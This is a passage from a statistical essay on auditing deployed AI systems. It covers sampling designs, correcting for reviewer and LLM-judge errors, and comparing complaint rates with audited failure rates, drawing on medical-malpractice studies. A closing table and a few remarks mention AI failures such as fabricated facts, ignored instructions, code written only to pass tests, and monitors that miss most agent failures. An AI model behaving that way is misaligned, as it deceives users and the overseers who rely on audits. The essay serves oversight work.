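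(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll use it for their WildChat sample, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

The rule covers a single category and assumes that reviewers recognise the failure when they see it, even if it appears only once. If the auditors find no failures in any of ten categories and want 95% confidence in all ten limits together, they can allow each limit a 0.5% chance of error, which raises it to 5.3/n.

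Williams and colleagues needed a still higher limit because they were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet. They assumed that their automated search would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they can count on finding a new kind only if it would occur at least about 20 times on average in a sample of that size. With 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of 0.00286%, nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three. The search found no new kind for GPT-5.4, which, if the assumptions hold, supports the claim that none was more common than this.

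### Stratified and clustered samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the operator divides the outputs into groups called strata, such as languages or products, and draws a set number from each, which guarantees enough outputs from small groups. The operator can also form strata using a risk score, which is a program's guess at how likely an output is to be a failure, and sample the risky outputs more heavily, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. The risk score should not use complaints as an input.

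Suppose a score marks 50,000 of the million outputs as high-risk, and auditors review 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the others.

| | High-risk outputs | Other outputs | All outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produced in the month | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures found | 400 | 21 | 421 |
| Weight (produced ÷ reviewed) | 25 | 475 | |
| Estimated failures (found × weight) | 10,000 | 9,975 | 19,975 |

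The weighted total gives the right prevalence of 2%. Without the weights, dividing 421 by 4,000 gives 10.5%, or about 105,000 failures in the month, and the reporting rate appears to be 0.8% instead of 4%. To avoid this error, the operator should store each output's chance of selection when drawing the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after the score or its threshold changes.

This estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample, even though it draws on five times as many failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 21 failures among the other outputs, each of which represents 475 failures in the estimated total. The variance of that total is the sum over the strata of N² × p(1 − p) / n, where N is the number of outputs in the stratum, p is its failure rate and n is the number reviewed. For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance is smallest when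 n is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)).

| Design, 4,000 reviews | High-risk outputs reviewed | Other outputs reviewed | Failures found | Standard error of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | about 200 | about 3,800 | 80 | 2,210 |
| Stratified in proportion to size | 200 | 3,800 | 80 | 2,120 |
| Stratified half and half | 2,000 | 2,000 | 421 | 2,210 |
| Stratified with the best split | 680 | 3,320 | 171 | 1,850 |

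With the best split, 4,000 reviews are as precise as about 5,700 in a simple random sample. The gain would be larger with a better score. Oversampling also helps engineers collect examples of failures, even if it doesn't improve the estimate. But it makes the audit less able to detect failures that the score does not predict. If auditors find no failures of a particular kind among the 2,000 other outputs, there could still be up to 1,425 of them in the month by the rule of three, compared with 750 if they found none in a simple random sample of 4,000.

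If the operator skips a stratum, the audit gives no estimate of its failure rate. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues filtered out purely technical conversations, such as coding help, before grading the rest. Anthropic explains that disempowerment is essentially irrelevant in these conversations. That explanation is plausible, and the filter saves a lot of grading, but to show that the rate of severe cases there is also below one in 1,000, the researchers would have to grade about 3,000 technical conversations and find none.

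In a clustered sample, auditors draw whole sessions and review every message in them. This saves reading, since a reviewer often has to read the earlier messages to judge a later one. However, failures tend to occur in the same session, so ten messages from one session provide less information than ten from different sessions. In the earlier example of 100,000 ten-message sessions, the 20,000 failed messages fell in 8,000 sessions. If half of those sessions have two failures and half have three, the variance is about 2.4 times that of a simple random sample with the same number of messages. Reviewing 400 whole sessions, or 4,000 messages, is then only as precise as reviewing about 1,600 messages drawn individually at random. Auditors who ignore the clustering will report a relative standard error of 11% when it is 17%.

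### A separate sample of complaints

The PPV could in principle come from the audit itself. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates it this way for reports of recurring breast cancer, by calculating the share of patients with a report in the random sample whose medical records confirm the recurrence.

For an AI system, too few of the randomly audited outputs would also have complaints, only about eight of 4,000 in the running example. If reviewers confirm three of the eight, the estimated PPV is 37.5%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 76%. The operator therefore needs a second random sample, drawn from the complaints. In the example, reviewers confirmed 200 of 500 sampled complaints, which gives an interval of about 36% to 44%. Because the sample includes a quarter of all 2,000 complaints, the finite population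 correction narrows the interval slightly further.

The sample of complaints should cover every channel and the whole period. It should not favour complaints that support staff forwarded to engineers, since these are probably justified more often than the rest. If emailed complaints are rare but important, the operator can sample them as a separate stratum and weight the results.

The complaint sample must not simply be pooled with the audit sample. Together they contain 280 failures in 4,500 reviewed outputs, which would give a misleading prevalence estimate of 6.2%. About two outputs will appear in both samples by chance, and reviewers can judge them once and count them in each.

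### Re-checks that were not random

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show how easily an audit sample can go wrong. They study users' hostility towards chatbots rather than chatbot failures, but their calculation resembles an estimate from confirmed complaints. Word patterns and an automatic moderation filter flagged 3.0% of 1.5 million user messages as possible mistreatment. A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages, and correcting for false alarms reduced the estimate to 0.90%.

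For the word patterns, Zeng and colleagues sampled up to 80 messages in each of eight categories. The share of correct flags was 37.6% without weights and 39.5% with them. These figures are close only by chance, since the share ranged across categories from 1.3% for identity hate to 82.4% for attempts to override the model's rules.

One of the researchers then re-checked 107 rows without seeing the language model's verdicts. Zeng and colleagues disclose that these were the first rows of each file rather than a new random sample. The file for the word patterns was sorted by category, so all 55 of its re-checked rows concerned profanity. The 91% agreement on those rows provides no evidence about rule-breaking prompts and sexual coercion, the two largest categories after the correction. In another file, the researcher and the model agreed on every re-checked row, but 22.7% of those rows were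 true cases, compared with 8.1% of the whole sample.

The order of the rows matters most for the messages that neither detector flagged. The researcher read 29 of them, all from the first part of the data, and found mistreatment in four, or 13.8%. If this rate held for all unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of all messages, many times the estimate of 0.90%. The 29 messages came from only three small blocks of the data, so the true share could be far lower. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their detectors miss a material share of cases, but without a random draw they cannot tell how large it is.

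Repeated messages add to the problem. Among the flagged messages, 37.4% are exact copies of earlier ones, so the published margins of error are too narrow, because they were calculated as if each message were independent. The data lack user identifiers, so nobody can check how many copies come from the same person.

The study's main finding, that hostility is more common after an assistant apologises, relies on a pattern that detects apologies. The researchers tested the pattern on 60 messages, all from the first 1.9% of the data because their program stopped collecting once it had enough. They note that reservoir sampling would have avoided drawing only from the start, though switching now would make their existing labels useless. In reservoir sampling, a program keeps the first 60 messages and then goes through the rest. It selects the message in position i with probability 60/i, and each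 selected message replaces a randomly chosen one of the 60. Every message ends up with the same chance of being in the sample, even if nobody knew beforehand how many there would be.

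## Reviewing the sample and correcting for reviewers' errors

Reviewers must decide which of the 4,000 sampled outputs are failures, and some of their verdicts will be wrong. When failures are rare, a small share of wrong verdicts can nearly double the measured prevalence and nearly halve the estimated reporting rate.

### Who judges the outputs

Experts can apply a written standard and check facts, but they are slow and expensive. Users know things experts don't, such as whether a meeting summary matches what people said. However, users judge by their own idea of a failure and overlook some errors. A language model can apply the written standard to far more outputs than people can. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues get labels from a model about 15 times faster than from human reviewers. Before relying on the model's labels for a policy, they compare them with the majority vote of three people.

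Reviewers need to see the whole output they are judging. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a model judged flagged messages from at most their first 600 characters. In 13% of cases, the words that had triggered the flag came after that cut-off. Excluding these cases raised the share of correct flags only from 37.6% to 40.0%, but it would be impossible to judge a coding agent's work from its first 600 characters.

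### Hiding complaints from reviewers

A reviewer who knows that a user complained will look harder for a fault and give the output less benefit of the doubt. Suppose reviewers wrongly fail 2% of sound outputs, but 10% of those they know drew a complaint. They would then wrongly confirm 120 of the 1,200 unfounded complaints in the running example, instead of 24. The 96 extra confirmed complaints raise the reporting rate by about half a percentage point, although users behaved as before.

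Blinding reviewers prevents this. The operator mixes the two groups of outputs, as in the linking procedure above, and removes ratings and complaint texts. It should normally also cut the conversation off after the output, because the user's next message may be a complaint such as "that's wrong". If a model judges the outputs, the operator must keep the same information out of its prompt.

Reviewers also need to follow the same procedure, with the same time and tools, for the outputs users complained about and the outputs sampled at random. If support staff spend twenty minutes on each complaint and auditors spend two minutes on each sampled output, the staff will find subtle errors that the auditors miss. The estimated reporting rate will then be too high, even if nobody marks a correct output as a failure.

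### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that reviewers mark as failures. Specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs that they pass. If p is the true prevalence, the share of outputs that reviewers mark as failures is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the failures they catch and the second counts their false alarms. With a true prevalence of 2%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%,

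q = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.016 + 0.0196 = 3.56%.

In a sample of 4,000 outputs, reviewers catch 64 of the 80 failures and wrongly flag about 78 of the 3,920 sound outputs. More than half of the outputs they flag are false alarms, because there are far more sound outputs than failures.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

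q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)
p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78 = 2%.

Without the correction, the operator would estimate 35,600 failures for the month. Dividing the 800 confirmed complaints by this number gives a reporting rate of 2.2% instead of 4%. If the same reviewers judged the complaints, their errors would affect the numerator too. They would confirm 640 of the 800 justified complaints and wrongly confirm 24 unjustified ones, so the PPV would appear to be 33.2% and the reporting rate 1.9%. Applying the same formula to the complaints corrects the PPV to 40%.

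False alarms distort the reporting rate more than missed failures do. Suppose experts check every output that reviewers marked as a failure and clear the false alarms, which takes only about 142 extra reviews for the audit sample. The estimates are then 16,000 failures and 640 confirmed complaints. Both are too low because reviewers missed some failures, but 640/16,000 is still 4%. Missed failures don't change the rate as long as reviewers miss the same share in both groups, which is another reason to use a single review procedure.

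The correction works only if the operator knows the reviewers' error rates. The table shows the corrected results for the same observed 3.56% under different assumed error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | Reporting rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 98% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 98% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
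| 80% | 97% | 0.7% | 11.0% |

A ten-point error in the sensitivity barely changes the estimated prevalence, but a one-point error in the specificity can cut it by almost two thirds. At an assumed specificity of 96%, the formula gives a negative number. Analysts usually replace this with zero, but that zero is not evidence that there were no failures.

The effect of such errors depends on prevalence. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for its errors only moved the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If 2% of the skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 7.3%. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled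 12.8% of 2,977 British police incident logs as showing some evidence of substance misuse. After people reviewed a sample of its labels, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false positive rate (one minus the specificity) reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured prevalence. They also distrust a sudden rise in prevalence until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the most influential ones, because false positives raise the measured prevalence.

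No correction helps if reviewers flag nothing, because an observed rate of zero is compatible with many true rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. It detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. Even where the judge flagged something, the rate could be corrected only to an order of magnitude, because sensitivity was measured per failure pattern and the formula requires it per conversational turn.

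### Few careful reviews or many cheap ones

If a model judge reviewed all one million outputs, sampling error would almost disappear, but the uncorrected estimate of the failure rate would still be 3.56%. An estimate from about 80 expert reviews would typically be no further from the true rate, even though those reviews would contain only one or two failures. An operator that wants to use cheap reviews therefore also needs some careful ones to measure the judge's errors.

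Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out a method for this. A model judges a large test set, people label a smaller calibration set that the model also judges, and the comparison gives the sensitivity and specificity for the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

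where n is the number of outputs that only the model judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound outputs and failures in the calibration set. More cheap reviews shrink only the first term. The denominator makes everything worse when the judge is poor. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns, the correction becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches one, the level of random guessing.

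Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. In 10,000 repetitions, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true values. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. The intervals were reliable there too, but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

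One could instead estimate the rate directly from the same expert labels, without a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate better than the direct one, although one judge was accurate enough on another benchmark. The judge in the running example isn't accurate enough either, as it would need a specificity of just over 99%.

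*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different formula makes better use of the labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's failure rate across all outputs and subtracts its average error in the expert-reviewed sample. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate and subtracts a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate in the sample and its rate across all outputs. Suppose experts find 2% failures in their sample, and the judge flags 3.75% of that sample but 3.56% of all outputs. The sample then probably has, by chance, a slightly higher failure rate than the outputs as a whole. With the best fraction for this example, 0.445, the estimate becomes 2% − 0.445 × 0.19%, or about 1.92%.

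We can use this paper's variance formulas to compare several ways of using 4,000 expert reviews when a model with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity has judged all million outputs. The last row instead uses the stratified sampling described earlier, with the model's verdicts as the strata.

| Use of the 4,000 expert reviews | Standard error, percentage points | 95% interval for a prevalence of 2% |
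| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts alone, random sample | 0.22 | 1.57–2.43% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the model's rate | 0.30 | 1.41–2.59% |
| PPI | 0.24 | 1.53–2.47% |
| PPI++ | 0.18 | 1.65–2.35% |
| Experts read about 890 flagged and 3,110 unflagged outputs, with weights | 0.13 | 1.75–2.25% |

PPI++ is as precise as about 6,100 expert reviews alone, and the stratified design is as precise as about 12,300. The cheap judge is most useful here for choosing what the experts read. All five rows depend on the experts being right. If they wrongly failed one sound output in 200, they would add 4,900 false failures to the 20,000 real ones, so a second expert should confirm each reported failure.

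The gap between the methods can be much larger with small calibration sets and poor judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict people's choices in Chatbot Arena comparisons, with only 40 to 50 human labels for calibration. The judges' specificity ranged from 44% to 74% and their sensitivity from 64% to 82%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are practically useless, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Guessing which answer a person preferred is probably harder than recognising an invented citation, so these error rates are weak evidence about judges that apply a precise standard.

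Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because PPI assumes that the expert sample comes from the same population as the outputs it corrects. Suppose the operator reuses last month's expert labels and prevalence has since doubled to 4%. The judge now flags 5.12% of outputs. PPI gives 3.56% and PPI++ with the old fraction gives about 2.7%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 4%. An operator with fresh expert reviews should therefore use PPI++ or the stratified design, and one with an old calibration set should use Rogan-Gladen.

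Even then, the judge's error rates must not have changed since the operator measured them. An update to the deployed system can break this assumption, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to recognise. The old calibration set must also be large enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 items, of which a classifier got 91 right. That was precise enough for measuring how often peer reviews overlap, which was the study's purpose, but the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. A calibration set that small would be no use for estimating a failure prevalence of 2%, because the false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

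Many cheap reviews are still better for detecting sudden changes or breaking results down by product and week, if experts regularly check the judge. A few thousand careful reviews give a more trustworthy estimate of the overall rate of a failure that takes specialist knowledge to recognize.

### Failures that model judges miss

Sensitivity varies with the kind of failure, which a single figure does not show. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that model judges do worse on errors that a model could correct only with a user's help.

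They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model make four flawed versions of each, inserting an error in a different way each time. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts instead deletes every account. That model and a smaller one then each revised all 2,000 flawed answers twice, once with a simulated user comment explaining the fix and once without. The researchers did the same for 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. The comments raised the share of inserted errors that the larger model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share of real problems it fixed from 70% to 89%.

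Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, without showing it the comment. The table gives the share of these cases in which it chose the revision that fixed the problem. In the rest, it chose the other revision or declared a tie.

| | Larger model's revisions | Smaller model's revisions |
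| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted errors | 54.6% of 205 | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real conversations | 34% of 215 | 54% of 274 |

In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. This suggests that a model judging answers is more likely to overlook errors it can't fix unaided.

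The results for real conversations are weak evidence. When a person checked the model's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors. The percentages also don't measure a judge's sensitivity, because an auditor has to decide whether a single answer is a failure, not which of two is better. When the judge compared the flawed answers with the originals, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time, so it could recognise the errors when little else differed.

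If model judges have this weakness in audits too, a complaint the judge rejects may still be justified. The user may know that a quoted price is out of date or that a function doesn't exist in their version of a program. Complaints and audits can therefore each reveal errors in the other. Even a thumbs-down with no explanation may be worth a second look, because on a subset of the inserted errors, a comment saying only that something was wrong raised the larger model's success rate to 89.7%.

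An operator can use this and still keep the first review blind. Reviewers first judge every output without seeing the complaint and record their verdicts. Experts then read the complaint and judge the output again. In the running example, reviewers catch 640 of the 800 justified complaints and the experts find the other 160, so the reviewers' sensitivity is 80%. To calculate the reporting rate, the operator should either use blind verdicts for both complaints and audited outputs or correct both. If it counts all 800 confirmed complaints but only the 16,000 failures that reviewers catch in the audit, the calculated rate is 5% instead of 4%.

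Complaints can be used to measure the reviewers' sensitivity only for failures that users reported. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of those but only 60% of unreported failures, which may be subtler. They would then flag 3.18% of the audited outputs, and correcting that rate with a sensitivity of 80% would give an estimated prevalence of 1.5% and an estimated reporting rate of 5.3%. To measure sensitivity for unreported failures, experts have to re-examine a random sample of outputs that the first reviewers passed.

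### When both sources contain errors

Most capture-recapture estimators built on a random sample assume that the sampled cases are classified correctly. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. As in the retirement community described earlier, some people volunteer for a disease test and staff later test a random sample of everyone, but the two tests may have different error rates.

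The method applies the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to people who only volunteered, people who were only in the random sample and people who were in both. For people in both groups, the simpler of the paper's two estimators uses the result from the random sample. It then combines the volunteers' corrected prevalence with that of everyone else:

cases = N × [φ × prevalence among volunteers + (1 − φ) × prevalence among non-volunteers]

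where N is the size of the community and φ is the share who volunteered. The operator must know N in advance, as well as the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

Ge and colleagues simulated a community of 1,000 people with 100 infections, in which people with symptoms were much more likely to volunteer. The voluntary test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the other test had 95% for both. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of infections over 5,000 simulations. For the last row, they used less accurate tests, at 80% and 85%.

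| People in the random sample | Random sample alone | Both sources combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| 100 | 38.2 | 31.0 |
| 300 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| 50, less accurate tests | 76.0 | 68.1 |

Combining the sources helped in every case, and the average estimates stayed close to 100. However, 45% of the infected people in this simulation volunteered, while only 4% of failures in the running example draw a complaint. Reviewing every complaint would therefore reduce the audit's standard error by only about 2%.

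The disease tests also come with error rates from their manufacturers, but an AI operator has to measure its reviewers' error rates itself. Ge and colleagues account for uncertainty in these rates with multiple imputation. They draw many plausible pairs of sensitivity and specificity from the validation data, estimate the number of cases with each pair, and pool the results. In their worked example, this increased the width of the 95% interval from 97.5 to 104.2 cases. The antigen test in that example was validated on 656 people, 553 of them without the disease. It missed 37% of infections but gave only one false positive.

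The method's main advantage for AI systems is that it allows reviewers' error rates to differ between complaints and audited outputs. An operator could have experts judge the 2,000 complaints and a model judge the audit sample, then correct each set of verdicts using its own sensitivity and specificity.

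## Estimating the reporting rate for each kind of failure

Once reviewers have judged the audit sample and the complaints by the same standard, the operator can estimate the reporting rate in two ways. The ratio estimator, which the running example has used so far, divides the number of confirmed complaints by the total number of failures in the period, as estimated from the audit. The overlap estimator is the share of audited failures that drew a complaint. The ratio estimator is far more precise when users seldom complain.

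### The overlap estimator and the ratio estimator

In the running example, auditors found 80 failures in 4,000 outputs. If the true reporting rate is 4%, users will have complained about roughly three of the 80, so the overlap estimate is 3/80, or 3.75%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 10.6%. In about one such audit in 26, users would have reported none of the failures, and the operator would estimate a reporting rate of zero.

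If auditors find f failures, and each has a chance r of having drawn a complaint, the share with a complaint has a variance of r(1 − r)/f. Dividing the standard error by r gives

relative error of the overlap estimator = √(r(1 − r)/f) / r = √((1 − r) / (r × f))

which is √(0.96/3.2), or about 55%. The term r × f is the expected number of audited failures with a complaint. The precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on about three outputs.

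For the ratio estimator, r = (complaints × PPV) / (p × N), the operator knows the number of complaints and the number of outputs N exactly. The PPV and the prevalence p come from separate random samples, so their errors are independent. When independent estimates are multiplied or divided, their squared relative errors approximately add up, provided that each is small:

(relative error of r)² ≈ (relative error of p)² + (relative error of PPV)²

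The squared relative error of the prevalence is (1 − p)/(np) = 0.98/80 = 0.01225. For the PPV it is 0.60/(500 × 0.40) = 0.003, or 0.00225 after the finite population correction. The sum is 0.0145, so the relative error of the reporting rate is about 12%, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.2% to 5.1%. Auditors would have to review about 83,000 outputs to reach the same precision with the overlap estimator.

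At low reporting rates, the ratio is more precise because it uses all the complaints in the log, whereas the overlap estimator uses only those about audited outputs. If reviewers check every complaint, the ratio's only remaining error comes from the audit and is close to 1/√f. The overlap estimator's error is about √((1 − r)/r) times as large, which is 4.9 times at a reporting rate r of 4%, 2 times at 20% and the same size at 50%. Above about 50%, the overlap estimator is more precise.

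The overlap estimator also needs no separate review of complaints, and it uses the same verdict on each output for both the numerator and the denominator. It stays correct even if the complaint log covers outputs that the audit excluded, which would make the ratio estimate too high. The operator can therefore use it to check the ratio estimate. If that estimate is 4%, between one and seven of 80 audited failures should have a complaint. If ten do, the complaint reviewers may be too strict, or part of the complaint log may be missing.

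### Malpractice claims in New York

The Harvard Medical Practice Study compared injuries in New York hospitals in 1984 with patients' malpractice claims. Its results show how inaccurate a ratio can be if it includes unconfirmed complaints.

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes the audit. The researchers drew 31,429 records at random from 51 hospitals. Analysts screened the 30,195 they could find, and two physicians independently reviewed nearly all of the 7,817 that the analysts flagged. The physicians looked for injuries caused by medical care, then judged whether the care had fallen below the standard expected in the community. An injury counted as negligent if their average confidence was at least 4 on a six-point scale, where 4 meant "more likely than not". They found 280 negligent injuries, which gave a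 weighted estimate of 27,179 statewide.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the same patients with statewide claims data. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim, which is 2.9% before weighting and 1.53% after (95% interval 0 to 3.2%). This is an overlap estimate, and the interval implies a relative error of about 55%, the same as in the running example.

Patients filed about 3,570 claims statewide, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Counting every claim as a report of a negligent injury gives a reporting rate of about 13.1%, more than eight times the linked rate. Localio and colleagues warn against this reading, because only eight of the 47 claims in their sample, a PPV of 17%, concerned injuries that the physicians had judged negligent. Multiplying 13.1% by 17% gives 2.2%, which agrees with the linked rate within its margin of error. An AI operator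 would make the same mistake by dividing all 2,000 complaints by the 20,000 failures, which gives 10% instead of 4%.

*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 14,700 records from 1992 and found a similar result. Software proposed 140 possible matches between patients and claims. Physicians kept the 18 in which the claimant was the same person and the claim concerned the same episode of care.

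| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated negligent injuries | 27,179 | 5,007 |
| Estimated claims | 3,570 | 837 |
| Claims divided by negligent injuries | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Sampled claims that concerned negligence | 8 of 47 (17%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Crude ratio multiplied by this share | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Linked reporting rate (95% interval) | 1.5% (0–3.2%) | 2.5% (0.1–4.9%) |

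The bottom two rows differ partly because so few claims matched. In Utah and Colorado, the linked rate was higher for injuries that caused significant or major disability, at 3.8%, but that figure is based on at most four claims.

Mello and Hemenway (2004) calculate in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* that negligently injured patients were on average more than 20 times as likely to file a claim as other patients. In the New York sample, 2.9% of the negligently injured filed a claim, compared with 0.13% of the others. Most claims were still unfounded by the physicians' standard because the other patients outnumbered the negligently injured by more than 100 to one. In the running example, users complain about 4% of failures and 0.12% of sound outputs, yet 60% of complaints are unfounded for the same reason.

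### The objection to the reviewers' judgements

These rates all depend on the physicians' verdicts, which Richard Anderson argues are unreliable. Anderson is an oncologist and chairman of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with a financial interest in fewer claims. In *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, he objects that the reviewers often disagreed, that they were not necessarily specialists in the care they judged, and that an average score of "more likely than not" was too lenient a standard.

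Anderson's best evidence comes from the study itself, in which a second team re-reviewed 318 records. One team found negligence in 16 records and the other in 13, but they agreed on only four. Cohen's kappa was 0.24 for negligence, compared with 0.61 for whether care had caused an injury at all. Brennan and colleagues answer that the two totals were similar, so the overall estimate should be accurate. In *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, Anderson compares this reasoning to not caring whether courts convict the guilty or the innocent as long as the number of convictions matches the crime rate.

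Researchers without a stake in an insurer confirm that the verdicts on individual patients are shaky. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert, in *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, compared three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado and found kappas of only 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent injuries. The estimated rates also varied substantially with how much agreement they required. The 93% agreement on negligence that Brennan and colleagues report is less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes the many records in which neither team saw an injury. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, calculates that the teams agreed in 73% of the rest. (He counts 79 such records, but the published table adds up to 69, which makes it 70%.)

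Anderson overstates how much the reviewers disagreed when he writes that at least one of them saw negligence in 58% of the injuries, although the study called only about 28% negligent. According to Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991), the 58% refers to errors in management, and the reviewers attributed nearly half of those errors to negligence. Anderson also relies on the same reviewers when he cites their finding that most claims had no basis.

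The reply about similar totals is only partly convincing. A prevalence estimate can be right even if many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as false alarms and missed failures cancel out. But two teams may reach similar totals because they are equally strict, and both totals could be too high.

A better reply is that the main conclusion does not depend on accurate verdicts on individual patients. If all 3,570 claims were justified, the reporting rate would be 13%, so the crude ratio is a ceiling if the total number of negligent injuries is right. Half of the victims could have filed a claim only if the true total were about 7,100, roughly a quarter of the estimate, and every claim were justified. Baker criticizes how people use the study but considers its finding that most victims do not claim well supported by other research.

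He is much more sceptical of the finding that most claims are unfounded, which rests on 47 claims. Baker notes that the study's own report lists 17 borderline claims that the reviewers might have wrongly rejected. Counting all of them as negligence would raise the confirmed share from 17% to about 53%, and the ratio estimate of the reporting rate from 2.2% to 7%. Even 7% is probably too high, because the reviewers would have to give patients who did not claim the same benefit of the doubt, and would then find more negligent injuries among them.

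Other checks on the confirmed share give conflicting evidence. Studdert and colleagues cite a ten-year follow-up in which the New York reviewers' verdicts agreed closely with those of the insurers' own experts in all but three of 46 litigated cases. However, *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006) reports that reviewers found no error in only 37% of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. This confirmed share of around 60% is not directly comparable to New York's, because the reviewers looked for medical error instead of negligence and knew that every patient had filed a claim. If it did apply to New York, the reporting rate would be about 8%, and more than nine in ten negligent injuries would still have led to no claim.

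The dispute is a reason for AI auditors to have a second team judge part of the sample, and to publish both how often the teams agreed on individual outputs and whether their totals matched.

### Four kinds of failure

An overall reporting rate can hide large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose the 80 audited failures in the running example fall into four categories, and reviewers now check all 2,000 complaints and confirm 800 of them. Each audited failure stands for 250 failures in the month.

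| | Failures in the audit | Estimated failures in the month | Confirmed complaints | Reporting rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 40 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Ignored instructions | 36 | 9,000 | 624 | 6.9% | 5–10% |
| Code written only to pass the tests | 4 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 2–22% |
| Privacy leaks | 0 | unknown | 16 | unknown | at least 2% |

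Because reviewers checked every complaint, the intervals reflect only the audit's sampling error. If reviewers had checked only the original sample of 500 complaints, they would have confirmed about four privacy leaks instead of 16, and the estimates for rare categories would be even less certain.

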